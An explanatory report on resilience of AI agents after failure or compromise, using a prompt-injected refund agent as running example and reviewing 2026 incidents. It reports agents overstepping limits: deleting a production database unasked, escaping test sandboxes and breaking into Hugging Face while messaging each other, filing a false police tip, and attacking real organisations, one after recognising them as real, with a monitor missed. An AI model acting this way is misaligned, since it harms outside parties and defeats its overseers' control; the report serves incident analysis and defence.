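# How AI risk frameworks should assess system behaviour after failure or compromise

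## What does resilience mean for an AI system?

Resilience is the ability of a system to maintain its essential functions during a failure or attack, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Engineers want it in power grids, hospitals and computer networks, and now also in AI systems, especially AI agents, which plan and take actions through tools, accounts or other software. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and tells the payment system whom to pay. A fraudster then sends an email containing a fake note from the shop, which says that management has approved the sender's refunds and that they should be paid in full. The agent treats the note as a genuine instruction and pays. Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.

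Someone working on prevention asks how to stop that email from working, perhaps with a filter on incoming mail or a model trained to ignore instructions from customers. Someone doing resilience analysis assumes that it has worked and asks what happens next. They want to know how many more payments go out before anybody notices, whether the fraudster can use the agent to reach other customers' records, whether honest customers still get their refunds while staff clean up, and how much of the money comes back.

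Security engineers routinely make this kind of assumption. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts its guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* from the premise that nobody can always keep a sophisticated attacker out, however good the design. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, likewise considers it necessary to assume that "incidents are inevitable".

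### The basic terms

A *failure* is any case in which the system stops doing what it should, or does what it should not, whatever the cause. The refund agent fails when it pays the fraudster, when it crashes, or when it turns away a customer who is owed a refund.

A *compromise* occurs when an attacker gains influence over part of the system, such as its inputs, memory, tools, credentials or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Failure and compromise can occur separately. If a thief has copied the agent's payment password but not yet used it, the system is compromised but has not failed. A rounding bug that overpays everyone by a cent is a failure without a compromise. NIST's security glossary defines compromise more broadly, to include unintentional disclosure and loss, so an agent that sent one customer's address to another by mistake might count. The narrower sense is more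 useful here because a shop with a thief in its systems must take steps that a shop with a bug need not, such as changing every password the thief may have seen.

*Reliability* concerns ordinary conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A refund agent that handles normal customer email for a month without a wrong payment is reliable in this sense. A fraudster's email falls outside those conditions, and reliability engineers usually leave deliberate attackers out of their calculations, so the agent could have a perfect reliability record right up to an attack.

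*Robustness* is the ability to keep performing correctly under unusual or hostile conditions, without needing to recover. A robust agent ignores the false approval and checks the order as usual. It also correctly handles a badly translated complaint or an upside-down photo of a receipt.

*Fault tolerance* is a system's built-in ability to keep working correctly when some of its hardware or software breaks. If one of the shop's two order databases goes down, the agent can read from the other without customers noticing. This kind of backup would do little against the email, because two copies of the same model reading the same line will probably make the same mistake.

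In the NIST chapter, *security* means keeping data and systems confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. For the refund agent, that includes keeping strangers out of the mailbox, protecting the payment password and controlling whose instructions the agent may follow.

*Resilience* concerns how a system behaves after something has gone wrong. For example, if a shop's AI agent starts paying fraudulent refunds, a spending limit might stop the tenth one. Staff can then take over the large claims while the agent continues with small ones, and the shop can cancel any payments the bank has not yet settled. Fault tolerance requires correct service throughout, whereas a resilient system may serve people worse for a time, provided that it maintains its most important functions. NIST expects a resilient AI system to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".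 Engineers use the term "graceful degradation" for losing function in limited, planned steps instead of all at once.

### Is resilience a part of security?

Writers often contrast security with resilience. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, a chapter on AI that runs on local devices, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) describe security mechanisms as preventing compromise and resilience mechanisms as keeping systems running when prevention is incomplete. This distinction works well enough for sorting tools.

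"Security versus resilience" is loose as a definition because, in the wording of the NIST chapter, "security includes resilience". The chapter's definition of security also covers the procedures for avoiding, protecting against, responding to and recovering from attacks. By that standard, a shop that can recover a fraudulent payment has better security.

Even NIST does not always describe the relationship between security and resilience in the same way. Its guide to cyber-resilient systems says the relationship depends on the definition of security. Under one federal definition, security overlaps with cyber resiliency without containing it, while under a broader one, resiliency can be treated as a specialty within security engineering. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped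 to produce, instead defines security in terms of resilience, as a system's being "resilient to technical interference".

Resilience also cannot fall entirely within security, because a bug or a power cut involves no attacker but may require as much recovery as an attack. The distinction that still holds is between preventing a failure and dealing with one that has happened, though security teams do both.

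NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice on the opening page, so the wording of its passage on security and resilience may change. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but that instruction does not affect this passage.

### Four functions

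Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into four functions: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. They are writing about whole societies, but the functions also apply to a single system. NIST's guide quotes a US government definition of operational resilience that uses the same four verbs for systems. The third column below gives Bengio and colleagues' examples for cyberattacks, and the last column applies the functions to the refund agent.

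| Function | Purpose | Against cyberattacks | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | Multi-factor login | The agent can pay only the card that bought the goods |
| Absorb | Keep critical functions going during the shock | Isolating infected systems while backup infrastructure carries on | A daily cap on payouts, with staff handling large claims |
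| Recover | Restore normal function | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Staff delete the false approval from the agent's memory and reverse payments |
| Adapt | Reduce vulnerability to the next shock | Reporting incidents to qualified bodies | The shop stops accepting approvals by email |

Resisting is an odd item in this list, because it happens before anything has gone wrong and much of it is ordinary prevention. Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their own glossary entry on resilience. Other authors put planning in its place. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) begins with anticipating disruptive events and preparing for them through risk management and continuity plans. NIST's glossary entry for *cyber resiliency* lists "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to". NIST's guide includes deterrence and prevention under "anticipate"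 alongside planning, so replacing resistance with planning changes less than it seems to.

Still, there is a stronger case for including planning. A written procedure for who may switch the agent off may affect what happens in the hours after the fraudulent email, even though it doesn't make the email less convincing.

### The curve of function over time

One can plot a failure as a curve showing the level of function over time. The function has to be the critical one, meaning the service or task that must survive. For the shop, it might be the share of refund requests that get a correct answer within a day.

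Suppose that share is normally 98%. The fraudulent email arrives on Monday, others copy it, and by Tuesday night the share has fallen to 80%. On Wednesday somebody notices and switches the agent off, and the curve drops to 40% because three people are answering everything by hand. On Friday the agent comes back with fewer powers, and the curve settles at 95% because large refunds now wait for a person. Another shop's share might return to its old level, or rise above it if the repair also fixed an older weakness.

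Eigner and colleagues describe resilience partly as the ability to reduce the magnitude or duration of a disruption. On a graph of performance over time, these are the depth and width of the dip, and its area combines the two.

Failure in an AI system can be hard to notice because of silent degradation, in which the system keeps responding normally while its outputs become less correct. On Monday and Tuesday of that week, the agent replies promptly and politely, so a dashboard that counted replies would show nothing wrong. NIST points out that older work on resilience and survivability assumes people can detect a disruption or its immediate consequences, whereas a skilled attacker may stay hidden for months or years. NIST also warns in the same guide that defenders may cause the visible disruption when they remove suspect components. This happened on Wednesday, so a manager who looked only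 at the sharpest fall in the curve would blame the people who stopped the fraud.

Some losses never reach the curve at all. If the fraudster had only copied customers' addresses, refunds could have run at 98% all week.

### Causes inside and outside the system

External causes, such as an attack or an outage at the company that supplies the model, come from outside the system. Internal causes include software bugs, drift and actions an agent takes unprompted. Drift is a borderline case. Eigner and colleagues explain that models get worse with age because the world changes, and the data they receive changes with it. For example, the shop may start selling concert tickets while the agent keeps applying what it learned about shoes. The change happened outside the system, but nobody interfered with the system, and the model no longer fits the data it receives.

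AI agents have given governments a practical reason to distinguish failures that start inside a system from those caused from outside. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies use the term "control incident" when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, and the agencies count prompt injection as an instruction.

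By that test, the refund agent that followed the instructions in the fraudster's email did not cause a control incident. It might have caused one if it had begun approving doubtful claims on its own to clear its queue faster. The shop's losses could be the same in both cases, but the repair would differ, because only the first case involves planted text that staff must find and remove.

An external cause can be unintentional, as when a customer types the wrong order number. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, showed a NIST workshop a list that separates intentional AI incidents, such as data poisoning and backdoors, from unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error. NIST appears to be moving towards a similar division. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering splitting its updated guidance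 into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The reason is that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unsafe decision. Resilience analysis has to cover all of these incidents, because customers need their refunds whatever the cause.

### Model, system and service

It also matters what is supposed to be resilient. The *model* is the program that turns an email's text into a proposed reply or action. The *deployed system* is the model plus everything the shop has connected to it, including the mailbox, the agent's memory, the payment tool and the spending limit. The *dependent service* is the refund process, which is what customers care about, and it also involves staff, a bank and perhaps a telephone line.

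Strength at one level does not guarantee strength at the next. When the supplier's servers fail, even a very robust model is no help to a shop that no longer has anyone who can process a refund by hand. A shop with an easily manipulated model, tight payment limits and two experienced clerks may get through the same week with little harm. NIST's guide puts the mission first and accepts that defenders may sacrifice less critical components to contain an attack. It also warns that resilient software is of limited value if critical personnel are unavailable.

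Most questions about behaviour after failure therefore concern the deployed system and the dependent service. A model has no spending limit of its own and cannot call the bank. Its robustness still matters because it affects how often the system and service have to deal with a failure.

### Other uses of "AI resilience"

The phrase "AI resilience" has become common, but people don't agree on what it means. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on the views of more than 50 experts, who mostly defined it in terms of their own field. Backup teams meant restoring what an agent had deleted or corrupted. Security teams meant treating an agent as a new kind of identity, governance teams meant proof for regulators, and infrastructure teams meant not being dependent on a single model and exposed to its outages, prices or plans. The backup and infrastructure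 definitions match the sense used above, since they describe recovery and absorbing a supplier's failure. Managing an agent's identity is mostly prevention, though it helps with containment, and proof for regulators is at best evidence that a system is resilient.

Resilience can also mean society's ability to cope with shocks caused by AI. Bengio and colleagues use this sense when they discuss media literacy programmes and the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. This is a different subject from the resilience of an AI system itself.

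## How does resilience analysis differ from secure by design?

Secure by design means building security into a product from the start, so that fewer weaknesses reach its users. MIT Sloan's *What is secure-by-design-AI?* describes it as treating security as a foundation instead of an add-on. *Secure Your Products*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes it as moving much of the security burden to technology providers, so that fewer customers suffer from bad settings or late patches. For example, if a software company sells the refund agent to hundreds of shops with a careless setting, every shop has to find and fix the problem, and some never will. CISA wants the software company to deal with it instead.

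CISA and its partners published three principles for software makers in April 2023 and expanded them that October. A maker should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable, and make security a priority for its leaders. These principles have more to do with running a company than with designing a system, but they also affect products. For example, CISA wants makers to include activity logs and multi-factor login at no extra cost. More than 200 makers have signed its pledge to follow the principles.

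### The steps for an AI product

In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries applied the principles to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the document, and contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments have since written more specific guidance for AI agents, including the October 2026 practices on control incidents, but the 2023 guidelines are still a good overview of the whole process.

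The company that makes the refund agent would begin with threat modelling, working out who might attack the agent, how, and with what results. The threats might include the fraudster's email, a stolen payment password and a customer who tries to read other people's orders. NCSC and CISA also want developers to consider how users, organisations and society would be affected if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly", so threat modelling already involves thinking about what follows a failure.

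The company next considers the parts it did not make. It will probably buy or download its model, and anyone who had tampered with that model or its training data would have a way into the system at every shop from the first day. NCSC and CISA advise developers to check their suppliers' security and scan downloaded models in an isolated environment, because a malicious model file can run an attacker's code. They also want model makers to publish cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The company can use it to check that it received the model its supplier released.

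The company then chooses the settings. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only one. Where customers need a choice, NCSC and CISA want a secure default and an explicit opt-in for riskier abilities. By default, the agent might be able to refund only the card used for the purchase, and a shop that wants to allow other cards would see a warning. Carahsoft's *Technology by Policy* (2024), summarising CISA's guidance, describes products that are secure by default as "resilient" against common attack techniques. By the definitions used here, "robust" would be a better word.

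Access limits follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. The agent needs to read orders but not edit them. NCSC and CISA also recommend restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, if necessary with safeguards that don't use AI. For example, an ordinary program could reject any refund larger than the original purchase, however persuasive the email.

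Before release, testers play the attacker, a practice called red teaming. They might send the agent hundreds of false approvals, some in other languages and some hidden in photos of receipts. The company fixes what it can and tells the shops about the remaining limitations.

After release, the company sends out patches, automatically by default. A new model or a reworded prompt can change an AI product's behaviour in unexpected ways, so NCSC and CISA advise developers to treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them first. Updates can also cause failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Drawing on their work with critical systems such as aircraft controls, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) cite this crash in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as a reason to examine how AI companies distribute updates.

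### Ten questions for executives

Engineers can carry out these steps only if managers give them time and money. Burnham, in *This new framework helps companies build secure AI systems*, describes ten questions meant to involve executives early. Keri Pearlson of MIT Sloan and Nelson Novaes Neto, a research affiliate there, condensed them from hundreds of technical considerations. The management questions cover whether an AI project fits the organisation's goals and budget, who governs it, which policies apply, how much security effort it needs and how to explain that effort to staff and others. The rest cover methods for assessing AI risks, controls against them, compatibility with existing systems, metrics for performance and security, and ways to keep monitoring and improving.

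C6 Bank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 30 million customers, tried the questions. Its executives identified 19 design considerations, and the bank then built a four-part platform that keeps experimental AI apart from the systems its customers use. This is useful, but it is thin evidence that the framework makes AI more secure. Novaes Neto is the bank's chief technology officer, and Burnham reports changes to plans and designs but does not compare how well the old and new designs withstand attack. Pearlson herself says the framework does not remove all AI risk.

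### Where the two approaches differ

Secure by design can also cover what happens after an attack. NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat security incidents as inevitable, and resilience analysis starts from the same assumption. They ask for incident response plans, trained responders, offline backups and logs of the system's inputs. They also advise developers to watch for both sudden and gradual changes in behaviour, be able to restore a known good state, and have alternatives ready for the most important systems. The MIT Sloan questions cover monitoring and adaptation, but not how a service would continue or recover after a successful attack.

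The two approaches therefore differ in emphasis and in the evidence they require. The table compares them in their typical forms.

| | Secure by design | Resilience analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Careful design and maintenance can stop most attacks | Something has already failed, or an attacker is already inside |
| Unit of analysis | The product and its supply chain | The critical function, including the people and services involved |
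| Question asked | How could someone break this, and how can we prevent it? | What do we lose, how far does the damage spread, and how do we recover? |
| Evidence accepted | Threat models, supplier checks, secure settings, results of red teaming | Results of real failures and exercises, such as what kept working and how long recovery took |
| Success | Attacks fail, and few weaknesses reach customers | The critical function stays above an agreed minimum and returns to a trusted state |

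Suppose red teamers send the refund agent 1,000 fraudulent emails and it falls for two. Someone judging the agent's defences would probably be pleased with a failure rate of 0.2%. A resilience analyst would start with the two emails that worked and ask how much money the shop paid out each time, who noticed, and whether honest customers had to wait. Both could use the same test if it continued after the agent was fooled.

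The 2023 guidelines are weakest on evidence that a system can recover. NCSC and CISA want developers to release a system only after security testing, but they set no similar condition for restoring one. A company could follow their advice to keep offline backups without ever timing a restoration or checking that the restored agent worked.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers of complex systems cause failures by drawing the system boundary around only the equipment or the algorithm, leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. They want developers of AI safety frameworks to consider recovery as well as loss.

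Resilience analysis also differs in how it treats time. Kott, Golan and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Resilience*, compare it with conventional risk management, in which analysts calculate risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. That formula has no term for time, whereas resilience analysts explicitly model how long a system takes to recover. A risk manager can count a long outage as a worse consequence, but the shop couldn't tell from a single risk score whether recovery would take an hour or a week.

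### Engineering resilience into a system

Developers can also design for resilience before release. The main guide is NIST's Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a discipline called cyber resiliency engineering. Bodeau and Graubart, who also co-wrote the NIST guide, had earlier argued in *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2017) that ordinary security principles were not enough, because other engineering disciplines do not assume a stealthy, persistent and adaptive opponent or aim to complete a mission while under attack. One of their principles is "Assume Compromised Resources".

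Ross and colleagues organise the discipline around the four goals in NIST's definition of cyber resiliency: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. They point out that a system can withstand an attack that nobody has detected. For example, the shop's daily cap on refunds limits the loss on Monday even though nobody notices the fraud until Wednesday.

During recovery, it is hard to know how far to trust what has been restored. If the shop's backup of the agent's memory already contains the false approval, restoring it will restart the fraud. Ross and colleagues also warn that attackers may use the confusion of a recovery to get back in, for instance by posing as the repair team. The shop can adapt before a failure occurs, for example by revising the agent's rules before it starts selling concert tickets.

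The guide contains 14 techniques for reaching these goals. Twelve work against both accidents and attacks, while the other two, deception and unpredictability, are useful only against an attacker. Ross and colleagues were not writing about AI agents like this one, but many of the techniques are easy to apply to them.

*Segmentation* means separating parts of a system according to how critical and trustworthy they are. For example, the model that reads customers' emails could run separately from the program that issues refunds, and send it only an order number and an amount. A fraudster who took over the model could still request a false refund, but could not give the refund program new instructions or use it to look up other customers.

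*Redundancy* means keeping several protected copies of critical resources. Besides its second database of orders, the shop could keep a clean copy of the agent's instructions where the agent cannot change it.

*Diversity* means using different components for the same job, so that they do not all make the same mistake. The shop could check large refunds with a model from another supplier, or with fixed rules that do not depend on the wording of emails. Ross and colleagues caution that diversity can be "more apparent than real", because different products may depend on the same libraries and infrastructure. Two AI products from different companies may also use the same underlying model, so the shop needs to ask suppliers which model each product uses.

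*Non-persistence* means keeping resources only for as long as they are needed. If the agent starts each email with an empty memory, a planted note cannot influence the next customer's refund. Payment passwords that expire after a few minutes are of little use to a thief the next day.

All four techniques can work before anyone detects an attack, which helps when an agent keeps replying politely while paying the wrong people. But the techniques can interfere with one another. According to the guide's table of interactions, non-persistence can complicate monitoring. If the shop wipes the agent's memory after every email, it may also erase the evidence of what the fraudster did, unless it keeps separate logs.

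Some of these techniques are also ordinary security measures. Segmentation resembles C6 Bank's separation of experimental and live systems, and privilege restriction is close to least privilege. Ross and colleagues assume that a system already has a foundation of basic security and reliability. Resilience analysts choose and judge controls differently from security reviewers. For example, a security reviewer would check that the refund cap exists and that the agent cannot raise it. A resilience analyst would also ask how large a loss the shop can bear, set the cap accordingly, and find out what happens to honest customers once the agent reaches the cap.

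Resilience and security sometimes conflict. Ross and colleagues accept that a system may have to run for a while in an unsafe or insecure state to continue or restore its function. A shop that suspects a compromise in the week before Christmas might let the agent keep handling refunds under €20 while staff investigate, whereas someone concerned only with security would switch it off.

### Resilience by design and by intervention

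Kott and colleagues distinguish *resilience by design*, where the system itself can limit and repair damage, from *resilience by intervention*, where that ability has to come from someone or something outside the system. They compare the first to a person's own ways of coping with a crisis and the second to a therapist's help.

They use two tests to tell these apart, integration and authority. Integration is how closely and constantly the parts that provide resilience and the rest of the system rely on each other, and authority is who decides when and how to act.

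Kott and colleagues apply the tests to self-driving cars. In their first example, a car owner pays a company to monitor her car remotely. When the company warns her of a compromise, she takes the car to any repair shop. The repairers are only loosely tied to the car and decide how to do the work, so this is resilience by intervention. In the second example, her car has software that detects attacks, repairs the damage and keeps the car driving, mostly without asking her. This is resilience by design, although she would still need outside help if the damage were too great for the software to repair.

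The third example is a robotaxi company that monitors its fleet from a depot, disables any suspect car and sends a team to it. Kott and colleagues also count this as resilience by design, because the depot and its staff belong to the same system as the cars. But if the system is a single taxi, the team comes from outside it. The same issue arises when a clerk switches off the refund agent. The clerk is intervening in the AI system but is part of the refund service, which the shop may have designed to include this step. The label therefore means little unless the system is defined first.

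Kott (2022), in the talk *Cyber Resilience*, says built-in resilience responds immediately, even when nobody outside can reach the system. But if an attack overwhelms it, the system has no further capabilities to draw on. Outside intervention makes better use of resources, because one centre can serve many systems and match its effort to the problem. Kott and colleagues add that if one outside helper cannot solve a problem, another might. However, outside intervention is slower, and the delay could be fatal if an attacker is steering a car down a motorway.

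In the talk, Kott argues for autonomous software defenders that can delete or quarantine suspicious programs. He would restrict them with rules of engagement and confine their destructive actions to the computer they run on, but he accepts that they may still damage friendly systems. He is concerned with military vehicles that may have no crew and no reliable radio link, where failing to act could lead to deaths. His argument is much weaker for an online shop, which can normally reach its agent and can stop refunds for an afternoon without serious harm.

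Even so, an agent can send many payments before a clerk reads the first alert, so the shop needs a built-in safeguard that acts immediately. This safeguard should be separate from the model, because a model that has accepted a false approval can't be relied on to recognise the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly compare trying to reduce risk only by adjusting the AI model to a fox guarding the henhouse. They suggest adding a separate "guard", a component that checks the system as it runs and that engineers can verify much more thoroughly than the model.

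Kott and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of resilience. In the shop, a guard could freeze payments within seconds. Staff would then take over urgent refunds, and outside specialists would look for anything the fraudster left behind. The shop also has to prepare for the specialists' work by keeping logs they can examine.

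## What happened after controls failed in recent AI incidents?

In 2026, several companies had to clean up after AI agents that got past their controls. In the four cases with fairly complete timelines, operators took from under ten minutes to about seven months to notice. No outside attacker was involved in any of the four. Each agent did something its operator never intended while working on a task the operator had set.

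### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. It ran into a login problem and, without asking anyone, deleted a storage volume that held the live customer database. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and happened on Friday 24 April.

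The backups were lost too, because Railway, the company that hosted the database, kept them in the same volume. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that a failure in one component can affect. Crane complains that he had only "a copy in the same blast radius as the original".

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished, so the alert could only help with recovery. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the service running but left large gaps in the data. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Firms that had signed up since the backup were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

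More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, which gives it as the time he had waited for an answer. A reduced service was already running by then.

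Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, confirming this. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Crane's confirmation is stronger evidence than the company's because he had just attacked Railway in public. The OECD entry, also dated 27 April, records "significant data loss", which fairly describes the situation that weekend but not the final outcome.

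Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. He does not specify which copy the data came from. Railway could recover the database all along but took days to establish that, and in the meantime the rental firms had to work as if the data was permanently lost.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

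In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a series of earlier warnings.

By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet against the rules, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed an internal software service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed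 on 7 July, and the next day agents were reaching the internet again through a different flaw in the same software.

OpenAI recovered quickly in early July and was testing again within three days. The responders had closed specific holes, but the agents had also been leaving one another messages on an improvised message board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important those messages were.

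Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some were credentials for a security monitoring tool. According to Fortune (2026), another technology company, Modal Labs, also reported access by an OpenAI agent.

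Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Its staff rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, IT Brief Australia reports. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet know whose it was. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

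OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* points out that this exchange is how OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face found out who had attacked it nine days after the intrusion began, close to the ten days reported in the press. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

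### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In the message, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote as if it were somebody who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

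Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. In a separate test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission. The model still sent several forms because it expected one more confirmation page.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Officials have not explained why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to know whether the filter would stop another false tip.

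Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police had not known about the tip until then and had to search the site's records for it. Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

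In its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal impact. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control kept the impact small.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The four cases spanned seven test runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

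Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, noticed the incidents at the time. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's public disclosure two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The fourth case, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

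Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and deleted some records. It continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python code. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it, and the model had a way into a security company's live database. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

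An unreleased research model stopped attacking on its own once it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its intended target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model then tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise. It looked for other ways to finish, got into an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and viewed one person's personal information. A working exit might well have ended the case before it affected anyone else.

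Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had found first. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true.

### The four cases compared

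| | PocketOS | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Philadelphia tip | Anthropic's hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard failed | 24 April | 26 May for the first known escape; 8 July for the one that led to Hugging Face | 18 July | January in the oldest case, April or later in the others |
| Time to detection | Under 10 minutes | 11 days at OpenAI, counting from 8 July; Hugging Face noticed sooner | 72 days | About seven months for the January case, around three for the April runs |
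| Spread | Live database, its backups, and the rental firms that relied on them | 41 servers and four code repositories at Hugging Face; OpenAI's own systems; other outside services | One false entry in police records | At least four organisations; 15 systems ran the malicious package |
| What stopped it | Nothing, the deletion ran to completion | Hugging Face's staff | The police site's spam filter | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped itself |
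| Restored | Partial service from an old backup within about 30 hours; the data by 27 April | Servers rebuilt and credentials replaced | No damaged system to restore | Repairs under way with two organisations in late July |
| Not restored | A weekend of normal business for the rental firms | Secrecy of the copied code and data | Police time spent on the matter | Secrecy of the copied data |
| Affected parties told | Rental firms were dealing with it by the next morning | 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began | 7 October, 81 days after the tip | 27 July for the first organisations, all by September |

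At PocketOS and in Philadelphia, the harmful action was complete before a person could have stepped in. Only a control already in place, such as a delay before deletions become final, could have changed the outcome. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added one there.

The hacking cases were much slower. Claude's test runs lasted at least ten hours, and OpenAI's agents were on the internet for about three days before they compromised Hugging Face. Someone watching with the authority to stop a test would have had time to do so. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff were watching and let the test continue.

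Most of the delay in telling victims came before the companies knew anything had happened. After discovery, OpenAI took a day to tell Hugging Face, while Anthropic took three days to contact its first victims and nine to tell the Philadelphia police. A legal deadline that started at discovery could have shortened the 81-day wait in Philadelphia by nine days at most.

Outsiders also did much to limit the damage. Hugging Face's staff, PyPI's automatic checks and the police spam filter all belonged to organisations that had no part in running the agents. Many of those who bore the losses were outsiders too. The rental firms had not chosen to use a coding agent, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers because of another company's test.

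### What the published cases leave out

These four cases can't be used to estimate how often controls fail or how long detection usually takes, because they are a selected sample. The PocketOS case became public because its founder wrote an angry post, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in.

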